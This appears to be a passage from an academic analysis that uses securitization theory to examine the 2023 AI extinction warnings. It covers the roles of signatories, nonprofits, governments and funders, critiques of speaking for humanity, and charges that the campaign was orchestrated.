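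Floyd kept the category of functional actors by narrowing it to those who endorse or contest securitization once it is under way, which excludes requesters, who try to start it. She also limits the audience to the people whom the issuer of a warning promises to protect or tells to stop. Unlike members of the audience, who speak for themselves, functional actors speak on behalf of others. Floyd lists five roles, all of which were filled in 2023.

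| Role | What the person or organization does | 2023 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Decides what reaches the public and how | CNN and The New York Times gave the extinction warning prominence; *Nature* criticized such talk in an editorial |
| Legitimater | Gives or withholds political approval | Von der Leyen repeated the warning; 12 members of the European Parliament endorsed its urgency but not a pause |
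| Epistemic community | Argues from specialist knowledge | Hinton and Bengio supported the warning; LeCun rejected it |
| Rebel | Protests as an ordinary citizen | PauseAI's members |
| Champion | Lends fame to the cause without producing the science | Musk and Wozniak |

The two nonprofits are hard to place in the table because they wrote the warnings. The Future of Life Institute was a requester, since it used the pause letter to ask governments for a moratorium. The extinction statement has no addressee, so the center looks more like a securitizing actor, someone who declares that a thing is under threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise treat scientists as securitizing actors and national governments as functional actors. That is nearly the reverse of Floyd's scheme, in which a government usually has to take the exceptional measures.

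The dates cause another problem. In Floyd's account, securitization exists once a securitizing actor frames an issue as a matter of security, and succeeds when someone adopts countermeasures. If only a government could do the framing, the securitization of AI can hardly have begun before leaders such as von der Leyen took up the warning. Musk and Wozniak would then have been requesters when they signed the pause letter in March. Kapoor and Narayanan, who attacked the letter, would have been what Floyd calls pre-emptors, people who try to prevent securitization from starting. Floyd allows people to change roles, so the nonprofits could have been requesters in the spring and functional actors by the time of the Bletchley summit.

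Floyd's list also has no role for an organizer. The Future of Life Institute got an expert like Bengio and a celebrity like Musk to sign the same text, gave journalists an advance copy and lobbied legislators. Someone who filled in the table without knowing this might assume that the five kinds of supporter acted independently.

The theory also leaves out donors who stay silent. Floyd argues that an arms industry can affect security policy just by being important to the economy, but becomes a functional actor only when it speaks up. By that standard, most of Open Philanthropy's grants were a background factor in the 2023 debate. The theory is therefore little help in assessing the claim that money shaped what people said.

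### When the threatened group is everyone

Floyd's distinction between the audience and functional actors works only if some people stand outside the threatened group. In one of her examples, British citizens who objected to President Trump's border policy were speaking for others. If AI threatens humanity, nobody is outside the threatened group. Hinton, Gebru and the protesters at Microsoft would all belong to the audience, because each could speak as a possible victim. The company heads who signed were possible victims too, and they were building the technology they warned about.

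Floyd concedes that the border can be fluid, as when a parliament represents the people in danger. For AI, it may be more useful to ask on whose behalf someone objects to a measure. Floyd mentions the writer Bjørn Lomborg, who thinks poor countries should put economic development before climate security. Critics of AI licensing who worried about start-ups were likewise speaking for a particular group, even though extinction would affect everyone. But asking this question means treating humanity as many groups with conflicting interests instead of as one group.

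Hobson and Olaf Corry regard that conflict as the main danger of speaking for the species. In their 2023 response to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed a policy of "existential security", they argue that such a policy is itself a securitizing move. It presents humanity as a single thing that needs protection, and someone then has to decide what protecting it requires. They fear this could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

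Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk is a condition that might lead to harm later. Governments that took emergency powers against every risk might never find a reason to give those powers up. Their most dramatic example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet. Hobson worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so this criticism came from inside the field.

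In 2023 the danger appeared in a few proposals but hardly at all in results. The clearest case was Yudkowsky's plan for airstrikes on data centers, and the governments at Bletchley agreed to nothing like it. Hobson and Corry's question about who gets to choose still applies to the extinction statement, which named a priority for the whole world but whose signatories were mostly academics and employees of AI companies.

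American officials usually described the danger in national terms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted how often certain themes appeared in official texts. In President Biden's executive order of October 2023, 20.3% of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6% concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the shares were 3.3% and 10.7%, and the commission referred to China 696 times. The different years and presidencies may explain some of the contrast, but neither text made humanity its main concern.

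Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Sears, who argues that earlier attempts to treat global dangers as threats to all humanity failed because rivalry led the great powers to put national security first. Nations also have clearer adversaries than humanity as a whole does. On this view, governments would tend to respond to a warning about humanity with policies for their own security. Britain did something similar in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

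Their treatment of the extinction statement is less convincing. They class it as the language of threat, which justifies emergency action, rather than the language of risk, which calls for precaution. But the statement uses "risk" or "risks" twice, never uses "threat", and requests no emergency measure. The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, where both worked, supported their research, but they recommend bringing AI into ordinary policymaking where possible, so they were not simply arguing for more alarm.

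### Credibility and the charge of orchestration

Haas's model best explains why the warning was credible, though it describes some of the signatories better than it does the organizations. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were recognized experts on AI when officials were unsure what to think about it. The Center for AI Safety was about a year old, and few politicians would have repeated its statement if only its own staff had signed it.

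The advocacy network model explains the charge of orchestration best. Campaigners routinely draft short texts, recruit famous signatories, brief journalists and raise money, and these practices explain most of what press investigations found in late 2023 without any secret plan. The suspicion arose largely because an advocacy network's work reached the public as expert testimony. Readers who took the extinction statement for a spontaneous outcry by scientists could reasonably have felt misled when they learned that a funded nonprofit had collected the signatures, even though the center had published the statement under its own name.

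Keck and Sikkink's model does not account for the few cases of real secrecy. In their model, a network depends on its reputation for honesty, so the AI Policy Institute would have had good reason to name its first donors, but it did not name them.

Floyd's scheme is less useful for explaining credibility or suspicion, but it distinguishes asking for exceptional measures, which the nonprofits could do, from having the power to take them.
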